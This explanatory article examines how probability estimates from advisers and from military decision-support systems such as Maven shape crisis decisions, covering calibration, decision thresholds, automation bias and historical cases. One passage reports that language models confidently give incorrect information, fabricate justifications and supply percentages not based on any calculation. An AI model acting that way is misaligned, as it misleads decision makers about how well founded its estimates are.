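# How numerical probability estimates affect senior decisions made with decision-support systems in a crisis

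## Probability figures, decision-support systems and crisis decisions: the basic terms

A probability estimate is a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how likely an event or outcome is. Presidents, ministers, military commanders and emergency chiefs receive such estimates when they must decide whether to launch a raid, evacuate a town or close a border. They often receive them in a crisis, a situation that combines high stakes, little time and incomplete or conflicting information. Some figures come from advisers. Others come from, or pass through, a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and offers assessments, options or recommendations to a person who decides. Scholars and practitioners disagree about whether such figures improve decisions or only make guesses look better founded than they are, partly because people use the same words for different things.

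### Analyst, operator and decision maker

Suppose an armed group holds hostages in a building and a rescue team is ready. The analyst estimates how likely a rescue is to succeed. The operator runs the software that sorts the drone footage and intercepted calls. The decision maker, perhaps a prime minister, chooses whether to send the team and answers for that choice.

The first two jobs can fall to the same person. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical military strike in which intelligence analysts ask the system for targets. It returns a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. A targeting analyst picks one and requests strike options. When the target seems about to move, the system offers a new option with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm. The authorising commander,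 with a military lawyer, weighs the risk of the target escaping against the added danger to people nearby. The memo's main criticism is that the commander formally decides, but the software and the analyst have already shaped the choice by ranking the targets and picking one.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, divides headquarters staff in much the same way. It recommends using AI to shrink the part of the staff that produces information, while leaving the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it largely intact.

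### Military systems in use in 2026

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used software to sort drone footage. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. It identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. After the strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list.

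US forces relied on Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These are officials' own figures, and the count of targets struck does not measure how many the system had identified correctly. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands in October.

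The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its "agents" are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) According to the release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists its first uses as military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

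Neither the release nor Klare's account mentions a stated probability of success beside the options, and a system can rank options without one. So a commander may well act on a system's assessment of what is likely or important without seeing it as a number.

### Four kinds of figure

When a number does reach the leader, it can have one of four quite different origins, and "70%" looks the same in every case.

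The oldest kind of probability figure is a person's judgement. In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance at 95%, the agency's deputy director at about 60%, and teams told to argue the sceptical side as low as 30 or 40%. Other views reportedly clustered around 70 or 80%. Each figure expressed how strongly someone who knew the evidence believed the claim, and none was produced by a formula.

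A simulation yields a different sort of figure, a frequency. The program draws random values for whatever the planners do not know (how many guards, how fast they react), simulates the rescue, records the result and starts again. If the rescue succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs, the program reports 70%. The Stochastic Model for Analyzing Combat Strategies, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE built for the US Joint Staff, uses random sampling in this way. In *Empowering Data-Driven Combat Strategies with High Confidence*, Schiavone cites one of its engineers, who explains that planners enter many guesses to find the bounds within which an answer must fall. The tool is for long-range planning and takes weeks to develop a strategy. Most faster tools are still only planned. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes a plan by the company Scale AI for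 agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight and give commanders "probability-weighted analysis".

With 1,000 independent runs, chance variation in the draws shifts the estimate by only about three percentage points either way. This narrow margin can mislead because it measures how precisely the runs estimate the model's probability, not how closely the model resembles the actual building and guards.

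The third kind is a classifier's confidence score. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle" in a satellite image, and the score is a number it attaches to its output. The satellite-imagery company Planet explains in *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds* that its scores run from 0.3 to 1 and indicate how likely a detection is to be genuine. IBM's *Confidence score*, a product documentation page, equates a score of 0.75 with 75% confidence that the software has identified the object correctly. Only a check against known cases can show whether three-quarters of the objects with that score match their label. That proportion depends on the base rate, meaning how common the object is before any new evidence comes in.

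Users can set a minimum score and discard everything below it. A person has to choose that cut-off, even where the scoring is automatic. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) interprets the use of Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations, as reflecting the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

Finally, an officer can ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for the chance that the rescue succeeds, and it will usually supply a percentage. The model generates that percentage the same way it generates the rest of its answer, as a likely continuation of the text. Unless the model has run some calculation, the number is not based on a simulation or a count of past cases. *AI for Military Decision Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such models can confidently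 present incorrect information and fabricate justifications for it. Some of these percentages may be quite accurate, but the officer cannot tell which ones from the wording.

Generative AI output can certainly reach a briefing. According to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, has reached 1.5 million users. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

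Some percentages given to leaders are not probabilities of the outcomes they care about. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system's plans were rated 97% "viable" and took under a minute to produce, while human planners' plans were rated 48% and took about 19 minutes. According to War on the Rocks, "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, not that it had a 97% chance of winning. The vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution", meaning a good start that experienced planners still had to finish.

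### Calibration and analytic confidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of 100 operations a 70% chance of success, about 70 should succeed. Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify, for example when only 70 of 100 operations given a 90% chance succeed. A single outcome almost never shows whether an analyst is well calibrated. Bin Laden was in the compound, but this did not show that the adviser who put the chance at 60% had judged the evidence badly.

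Good calibration is also not enough. If half of all past rescues succeeded, an analyst who says 50% every time will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell a good plan from a bad one.

Analytic confidence is a judgment of how good the evidence behind an estimate is, as distinct from how likely the event is. Two analysts may both put the probability of an event at 70%, one after a week of surveillance and an interview with a released hostage, the other after a single call from an informant. The second estimate could easily move to 40% or 90% by the next morning, which matters to a decision maker who can wait until then.

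People blur the two in everyday usage. James Clapper, director of national intelligence during the Abbottabad debate, later dismissed its "percentages of confidence", a phrase that could refer to either, as "not particularly meaningful". Software makers add to the confusion by calling a classifier's score "confidence". Critics speak of an illusion of rigour when a bare number leads people to believe that an estimate rests on stronger evidence than it does. Obama made a similar complaint when he told an interviewer that his advisers' figures had "disguised uncertainty".

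### The decision threshold

A decision-maker needs more than a probability to choose whether to act. Friedman argues that nobody can coherently support a policy without believing that its chance of success is large enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. The decision threshold is the probability of success above which acting is better than not acting.

The hostage rescue shows how to find it. Let a successful rescue be worth +100, a failed one −200 (hostages and soldiers die), and waiting 0. Write *p* for the probability of success. The expected value of acting is each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability, added together:

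*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × (−200) = 300*p* − 200

Acting is better than waiting when its expected value is above 0, which happens when *p* is above 200/300, or about 67%. At 70% the expected value is 70 − 60 = +10, so the team should act. At 60% it is 60 − 80 = −20, so the team should wait.

An adviser might describe either situation as "a good chance". This verbal probability, or likelihood given in words, would then cover two estimates that call for opposite decisions. Similarly, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the report later said the chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten. But the commandant of the Marine Corps had understood that the plan should work, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it.

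The threshold depends on values, which are for the decision maker to set. It equals (*W* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*), where *S*, *F* and *W* are the worth of success, failure and waiting. If the captors have begun to kill hostages, so that waiting is worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 150/300, or 50%. The same 60% estimate now exceeds it, which favours the rescue. Estimates of the dead and injured also enter the calculation, since a figure such as "about 150 dead" helps determine the worth of failure.

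Which event the number describes also matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the hostages are in the building and, if they are, an 80% chance that the assault frees them. Both figures are well above the 67% threshold, but the rescue succeeds only if the hostages are there and the assault frees them. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is below the threshold.

The same reasoning applies to crises outside war, often with a very different threshold. Suppose evacuating a town causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not a flood comes, a flood causes a loss of 20 if people have stayed, and evacuation prevents all of that loss. The mayor should then order an evacuation if the probability of a flood is above 1/20, or 5%. A health minister deciding whether to close schools early in an epidemic faces the same kind of choice with less reliable inputs, because the course of an epidemic depends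 on how people behave. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, which lack accurate models and direct observations. The extreme case is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. The formula still holds in that case, but there is no agreed probability to use in it.

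### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

When an estimate comes from a machine, the decision maker also has to judge how far to rely on it. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people act on a wrong cue from the system, as when a team storms the house the software marked even though a scout has reported it empty. In an error of omission, people miss something the system did not flag, such as a second group of guards.

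Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace automation bias to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and training. One of their examples involves no AI: the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution as a result.

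Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice even when that advice is more accurate than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. They also point out that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms. Such a person may show appropriate reliance, accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

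On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps had not been updated to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It remains unclear whether AI played a part. On the evidence so far, the outdated map explains the strike better than misplaced trust in software does, although a commander could not have told from a high score on a target list that the map was out of date.

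### The competing views

Friedman and others who favour explicit probabilities argue that every decision to act already assumes some chance of success, and that leaders choose better when advisers state that chance openly. The sceptics Friedman calls agnostics reply that war and international politics are too complex for estimates to be reliable enough to use. Others object that even when analysts can estimate probabilities, putting numbers on them does harm because it makes guesswork look rigorous. A more cynical view is that officials and analysts will keep their estimates vague, whatever the merits of precision, because a clear number makes them easier to blame.

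The disagreement over figures from machines is different. Critics of military AI such as Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear that hurried commanders will defer to outputs they cannot check. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think it could be just as harmful if people reject good advice because it came from a machine.

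## The case for giving leaders explicit probabilities

Advocates of explicit probabilities start from the decision threshold. If the prime minister in the hostage example sends the team, she is acting as if the chance of success were above 67%, even if she has never thought of a number or believes that nobody could know the odds. If an adviser leaves the figure unstated, the decision still depends on it, but other people cannot check it.

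Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, has developed the case for explicit probabilities with the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Friedman argues that if nobody could judge a policy's chances of success, nobody could say that one policy was more likely to work than another, and there would be little left to debate. Most sceptics don't go nearly that far and object only to exact figures. Friedman replies that the worse people are at judging uncertainty, the more important it is to use whatever insight they have. These arguments do not show that the figures are accurate. Friedman grants that a probability is only one part of a sound decision, since leaders still have to work out what could happen, how damaging each outcome would be and whether to wait for more information.

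### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The argument is much older than decision-support software. Sherman Kent helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which wrote the US government's most authoritative intelligence forecasts. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had understood something much lower. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the board that had approved the text, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

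The board had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on how likely the attack was. Kent blamed this partly on carelessness, but he also thought that analysts faced with a hard estimate look for a phrase that sounds definite without making them responsible for it.

Kent proposed tying a few words to bands of odds, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take about 12 points. He had first tried eleven grades of likelihood but dropped them because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. He also kept the word "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Modern advocates who cite Kent in support of percentages are therefore going further than he did.

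Kent called the colleagues who resisted his fixed vocabulary for probability "poets". One of them complained that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers were poets too, and would miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chose it. This seems to me a better argument for figures than for his vocabulary, since a reader can understand "75%" without looking at a glossary.

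### How differently people read the same word

Kent's board had only a handful of members, and he told the story some thirteen years later, but a survey published alongside his essay suggests the same. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported the percentages that 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon assigned to each of 41 expressions. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one.

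| Expression | Most common reading (analysts / policy officials) | Share within 10 points of it (analysts / policy officials) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% / 90% | 99% / 94% |
| Probably | 75% / 70% | 90% / 86% |
| Good chance | 70% / 70% | 81% / 81% |
| Possibly | 50% / 50% | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% / 70% | 49% / 55% |

The results show more agreement about probability words than Kent's story suggests. People broadly agreed about "probably" and "almost certainly", but they disagreed about looser phrases such as "serious possibility", for which the main range of answers ran from 25% to 95%. However, Wark's test for agreement allows a spread of 20 points. He put the agreed meaning of "probably" at 60 to 80%, which includes the 67% threshold in the hostage rescue, so two ministers could accept the same definition and draw opposite conclusions from it. The respondents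 were also volunteers, and Wark thought that some opponents of numerical definitions had not replied.

The law has a similar problem. Friedman cites a survey in which federal judges gave a percentage for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Their answers averaged 90% but ranged from 50% to 100%. Judges use that phrase throughout their careers, so people can evidently know a term well and still disagree about what it means.

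Later researchers measured the range of probabilities a phrase can convey, not just a single best guess. The psychologists Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, with colleagues, asked people to rate how well different probabilities fit a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely). Someone might give "very unlikely" a 1 at 10%, a 0.5 at 20% and a 0 at 50%. Plotted, the ratings form a curve whose peak is the best-fitting probability and whose width shows how vague the phrase is for that person. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) used this method with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, who rated eleven probabilities against eight phrases, and compared the results with those from 27 British analysts. In both groups, the average peaks put the phrases in the same order as official scales of probability words.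 But averages hide how much individuals differ, and a decision maker who will act only above a certain probability needs to know more than the order of the phrases.

The same team studied how people outside government read sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. The panel defines "very likely" as above 90% and "unlikely" as below 33%. Participants could consult these definitions, but only 27% of the British participants' best estimates, and 25% of the Australians', fell within the panel's ranges. Senior officials may read more carefully than these participants did. Ho and colleagues also note that people tend to assume others understand such phrases as they do, which would explain why nobody on Kent's board had thought to ask what the others meant.

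Analysts may also not use the likelihood terms they have defined. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) discusses the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included a scale of fourteen such terms. The agencies used none of them in the key judgements and gave levels of confidence instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only "moderate confidence". A president could not tell from this whether the NSA thought the claim less likely or had weaker evidence for it.

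### The Bay of Pigs estimate

Friedman's leading example is the "fair chance" of success that the US military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Records from 1961 show that the estimate had other problems besides the ambiguous word "fair".

On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, their evaluation of a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles on the island. They expected the landing to succeed if it met only light opposition, but ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Without one or the other, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. The Chiefs had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports. After listing these reservations, they gave the plan a "fair chance" of success but did not express that chance as a number.

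It was also unclear what the chance depended on. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* ties the phrase to the condition that significant local support develop within the first two days. The chiefs may therefore have been judging the invasion's chance of success *if* Cubans rose up, which is higher than its overall chance of success.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara told an official inquiry that May that the chance of uprisings had been perhaps four or five in ten. President Kennedy had ruled out American intervention, and if the invasion could succeed only with an uprising, its overall chance of success was at most 40 or 50%, however well the landing went. Leaders could have seen this limit if the chance of an uprising had been written down, even without knowing what "fair" meant.

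The report's author was Brigadier General David Gray. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) states that Gray's committee gave the chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation, which they toned down. The chiefs saw themselves as briefing officers on someone else's operation and thought it improper to volunteer opinions, and the new administration took the lack of open criticism as approval. Gray later said his committee had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". When the historian Peter Wyden interviewed him in 1977, Gray was still deeply troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

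The best-known estimate, three in ten, comes from Gray's account to Wyden, whom Friedman, Baker and colleagues cite when they write that the chiefs had privately agreed on about 30%. Gray was recalling it some fifteen years later and had good reason to remember his doubts as clearer than they had been. But McNamara testified only weeks after the invasion that the chiefs had considered the plan marginal and still thought its chances good enough to go ahead. If he was right, the chiefs had given Kennedy a lukewarm endorsement rather than a warning, and he did not know how lukewarm it was.

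McNamara's position is a problem for the advocates because he understood that the odds were poor and supported the invasion anyway. One reason was that he expected the exiles, if beaten on the beach, to carry on as guerrillas, so that the world would not see a total defeat. He thought failure would do limited damage, which lowered the chance of success he required. But Kennedy had by then moved the landing from the town of Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, where swamps surrounded the beaches and the mountains were 80 miles away. A better probability estimate would not have corrected McNamara's mistake, because he had misjudged how damaging failure would be.

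The change of site also meant that the February estimate referred to a plan that nobody carried out. General Earle Wheeler, director of the Joint Staff, told the inquiry that he had thought the new version had "less than a fair chance of success" and that the staff had spent no more than 48 hours on it. A percentage would have gone out of date just as quickly, but it might have prompted somebody to ask whether it still held.

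An explicit estimate can help only if it reaches the decision maker. One team of officers did give an explicit figure after visiting the exiles' training camp in late February, the only one on record, putting the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15. The team also reported that the attack would fail without surprise, so the chance of success was at most 15%. Yet according to Bates and Rosenbloom, the chiefs then told the president that the plan could be expected to achieve initial success. The team had done what Gray later wished he had done, but it made no difference because the chiefs did not treat the danger as serious.

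### Why the best option may not be worth taking

Advisers can also avoid saying how likely an option is to succeed by comparing it with the alternatives. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers. He told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success in this important mission". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), point out that an option can have the best chance of success and still not be worth taking. Obama needed to know whether the reinforcements would raise the chance of success enough to justify sending them, and McChrystal did not address this explicitly in his report.

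Suppose success in the war is worth 100 units more than failure, and the extra troops would cost 15 units in lives and money. If they raise the chance of success from 20% to 30%, the expected gain is 10 units and the president should refuse, but if they raise it to 50%, the gain is 30 units and he should agree. Sending the troops offers "the best prospect for success" in both cases, so he cannot use that phrase to decide.

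McChrystal's wording was not unusual. Friedman and colleagues note that US military doctrine tells planners to find the course of action with the greatest chance of success, but not necessarily to estimate that chance. Software that ranks options without giving probabilities leaves out the same information, so a commander cannot tell from the ranking whether the top option is a good plan or merely the least bad of several poor ones.

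In experiments on 407 national security officials, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that those who read numerical probabilities were, if anything, less willing to support risky action. This is evidence against critics' worry that such numbers would embolden leaders.

### Scoring estimates after the event

The remaining argument is that explicit probabilities make analysts accountable, because others can later compare the estimates with what happened. A common method counts the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, then squares the difference between the outcome and the estimate. Lower scores are better. Yugoslavia was not attacked in 1951, so the member of Kent's board who had meant 20% would score 0.2², or 0.04, and the one who had meant 80% would score 0.64. Kent himself, at 65%, would score about 0.42. But they had all agreed to the phrase "serious possibility",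 which nobody could score, so each of them could have claimed afterwards that he had been right.

A single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability estimate was accurate, so testing accuracy requires many estimates, on questions precise enough for a judge to settle. Tetlock's forecasting project met both conditions between 2011 and 2015. Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 of its forecasts to show that rounding percentages until they are as coarse as common verbal categories makes them less accurate. Mandel and Alan Barnes could study the calibration of more than 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts because those forecasts used numerical probabilities.

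Many analysts fear that a record of their numerical estimates will be used against them. Friedman thinks vague estimates may expose them to more criticism, because critics can choose the least flattering reading once they know the outcome. His evidence comes from experiments and a review of past intelligence failures, and he says only that it "suggests" the usual view is mistaken.

After the Bay of Pigs, McNamara wanted every decision and action in writing because that would "engender responsibility". Gray's memo was in writing, but "a fair chance" was too vague to hold anyone to. A president makes too few decisions of this kind for anyone to measure his advisers' accuracy from those alone. Accuracy is easier to measure for analysts who answer hundreds of smaller questions, and easier still for software that attaches a score to every object it detects, if someone later checks what each object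 was.

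## The case against putting numbers on crisis judgements

Opponents of numerical estimates worry that a number can make a judgement seem better supported than it is. If General Gray had written "three in ten" before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy would have known what his military chiefs believed, but he might also have thought their evidence was solid when it was thin. Some opponents add that analysts reason in words and make mistakes when they convert their judgements into percentages. Others think a crisis is too unlike anything before it for a probability to mean much.

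### The illusion of rigour

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst who later taught intelligence analysis at the agency, recalled "a real injunction" there against using numbers to explain probability (WUSF, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, 2014). He said a 67% chance "sounds really precise" and makes it seem that analysts know what will happen when they don't.

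Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". The 2007 National Intelligence Estimates, the US agencies' joint assessments, said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues quote both, along with a 2015 note in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, told analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. The DIA had once been more open to them. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that the agency experimented with percentages in January 1976, and that Samuel Wilson, one of its directors in the 1970s, wondered why analysts could not state odds as weather forecasters do.

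False precision could harm a decision by hiding how weak the evidence is. A jury needs reliable evidence to convict, even if guilt seems probable. Likewise, a prime minister might rightly hesitate to send a rescue team on one informant's word, but an estimate of "70%" could remove that hesitation. She might give the analyst's opinion too much weight, whether or not it favours the rescue, or see no reason to wait for another night of surveillance. Friedman and colleagues' tests on national security officials contradicted these predictions.

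The best reply is that a percentage can report an uncertain belief exactly. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) explains this with a bet. Suppose an analyst must choose between two ways to win the same prize. The first wins if a foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second wins if someone draws a red marble from an urn of 30 red and 70 black ones. An analyst who prefers the urn must think the leader's chance of falling is at most 30%. An experimenter could find the analyst's probability by changing the mix of marbles until the analyst has no preference. The analyst can make these choices with strong or weak evidence, so anyone who reports the figure should describe the evidence separately.

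Vague words can also exaggerate a risk. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10%, a reader with no reason to favour one part of that range would reasonably take it to mean 5%. An analyst who calls a North Korean nuclear attack "remote" may mean one in a million, but 5% would be alarming. The DIA's scale grouped "possible", "might" and "do not know" together, so a reader could not tell a moderate chance from no estimate.

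This is a good argument against banning numbers, but it does not fully address Pollack's worry about what a busy listener will conclude. Much of that worry concerns the second digit, though. An adviser who says "about two in three" conveys nearly as much as one who says "67%", without suggesting that anyone measured it. The danger is probably greater with a simulation, because its narrow margin of error looks like scientific evidence.

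Pollack also warns that a 5% event will happen if one waits long enough, and gives the American victory at Midway in 1942 as an example. But a 5% estimate means that such events should happen about one time in 20, and an adviser who had called the victory "very unlikely" would have looked just as wrong.

### Thinking in words, reporting in numbers

People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, especially when it comes from gaps in their knowledge. Dhami (2018) suggests that they find words easier and more natural, and that words let them convey how unsure they are of the judgement itself. An analyst who thinks a rescue is "likely, though I wouldn't swear to it" cannot record that reservation on a form that accepts only a percentage.

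Friedman and colleagues compare giving a percentage to speaking a second language. Some of the resulting errors might be random. An analyst who means "likely" might write 65% on Monday and 70% on Tuesday on the same evidence, and those figures fall on either side of the 67% threshold for the hostage rescue. Other errors might all run in the same direction, which would make them easier to correct by training. There is some evidence for this objection, since having to give numbers made people in the same researchers' experiments more overconfident, particularly the least accurate ones.

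Experienced staff may also find formal scales a nuisance. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments reported in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, that very few used the official US framework for expressing probability. The practitioner found ordinary words more effective and thought the seven-point scale unsuited to the quick emails and phone calls in which analysts often do their best work. But the same practitioner called analysts "quite unlikely" to use the scale, then added, perhaps as a joke, that this meant "less than 30 percent of the time".

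Supporters of numerical estimates reply that somebody has to translate the words into a probability anyway. A prime minister who hears "likely" must still decide whether the chance is high enough to act on, and she knows less about the evidence than the analyst does. An official vocabulary does not remove the problem. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that making analysts choose among seven terms in effect makes them choose among seven numbers. Analysts can at least practise giving figures, and they can explain their reasoning in words alongside.

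### Deep uncertainty

Some sceptics doubt that there is a meaningful probability to express. James Mattis, a general who later became US defence secretary, wrote in 2008 that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action with accuracy. Friedman quotes the passage as the extreme form of this view.

An insurer can use its records to estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the crash rate (the base rate) among many similar drivers (the reference class). A crisis may have no obvious reference class, or several. Before the raid on bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, President Obama thought about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and about "Black Hawk Down", the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, he recalled in The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (2011). His special operations commander, William McRaven, could point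 to the compounds that US forces were raiding every night in Afghanistan. These precedents suggest very different odds, and no calculation could show which one the Abbottabad raid most resembled.

A list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from his book with the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King, the economist John Kay defends Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "unknown unknowns". In the hostage rescue, the staff might divide 100% between "the team frees the hostages" and "the guards repel the team" without imagining that the captors have a tunnel, so the percentages would be wrong even though they added up. But Kay and King blame the American failures in Iraq on officials who allowed too little challenge to the prevailing story, not on unknown unknowns. Better percentages would not necessarily have fixed that.

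Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that analysts often cannot list every possible answer, but treat that problem as beyond the scope of their article. Their advice to break broad questions into yes-or-no ones partly addresses it. An analyst asked whether the hostages will be free by morning can allow for unforeseen trouble by lowering an estimate from 80% to 70%, but nobody can check whether ten points is the right allowance. The value assigned to failure is also uncertain, because an unforeseen outcome, such as a clash with a neighbouring state, could be far worse than the −200 in the calculation.

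### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making, a way to compare plans without first agreeing on probabilities. Planners use it mainly for long-range problems such as water supply. A computer typically runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, but the hostage rescue is simple enough to work through on paper.

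The staff begin by listing three strategies. They could assault the building at once, keep negotiating, or negotiate with a team in position. The team would go in only if a camera showed the hostages inside and the guards careless, or if the captors started killing.

Next they list possible futures, without saying how likely each one is, and work out how every strategy would fare in each. The values below are invented but use the same scale as before, where a successful rescue is worth +100 and a failed one −200. Putting a team in position scores less than a successful immediate assault because delay gives the captors time to do harm. It scores slightly below zero in two futures because the captors might spot the team.

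| Future | Assault at once | Keep negotiating | Negotiate with a team ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostages inside, guards careless | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Hostages inside, guards alert | −200 | 0 | −20 |
| Hostages moved elsewhere | −200 | 0 | −10 |
| Captors about to start killing, guards careless | 100 | −50 | 20 |

The staff then look for the futures in which each strategy fails. An immediate assault is a disaster if the guards are alert or the hostages are no longer there. Negotiation alone goes badly if the captors are about to start killing. Keeping a team ready avoids very bad results in every future, though it never gives the best one.

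Staff can compare the strategies by regret, the gap between a strategy's result and the best result available in the same future. The largest regret is 200 for the assault, 150 for negotiation and 80 for keeping the team in position. Staff who wanted tolerable results across all four futures would keep the team in position, then look for ways to improve that plan where it does worst and run the comparison again.

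Probabilities can still be used at the end, when the prime minister only has to judge whether the assault's chance of success is above a threshold, rather than estimate it exactly. Suppose the two futures in which the assault works are as likely as each other, and so are the two in which it fails. The assault then has a higher expected value than keeping a team ready only if its chance of success is above about 73%. This is higher than the original 67% threshold because keeping a team ready is a better alternative than waiting.

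Advocates of explicit probabilities can answer that the method still depends on judgements of likelihood. Staff who leave a future out of the table are treating it as too unlikely to matter, and they cannot include one that nobody has thought of. Keeping the team in reserve is cautious, but it gives up 60 points if the guards are careless and the captors patient. The method is most useful when it leads planners to a better option, as it does here. A plan with reserves may also cope with some surprises that nobody listed.

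### The bin Laden raid

The CIA brought Obama evidence about the Abbottabad compound in August 2010. *How It Went Down* (Allison, 2012) reports that over the next eight months officials held 40 intelligence reviews, in which they examined whether the man inside was someone other than bin Laden. According to the Indonesian newspaper Kompas (2011), the lead analyst, known as John, and his team came up with five or six alternative explanations, but bin Laden was always the best one. By about February 2011 John was telling his superiors that the information was unlikely to get much better.

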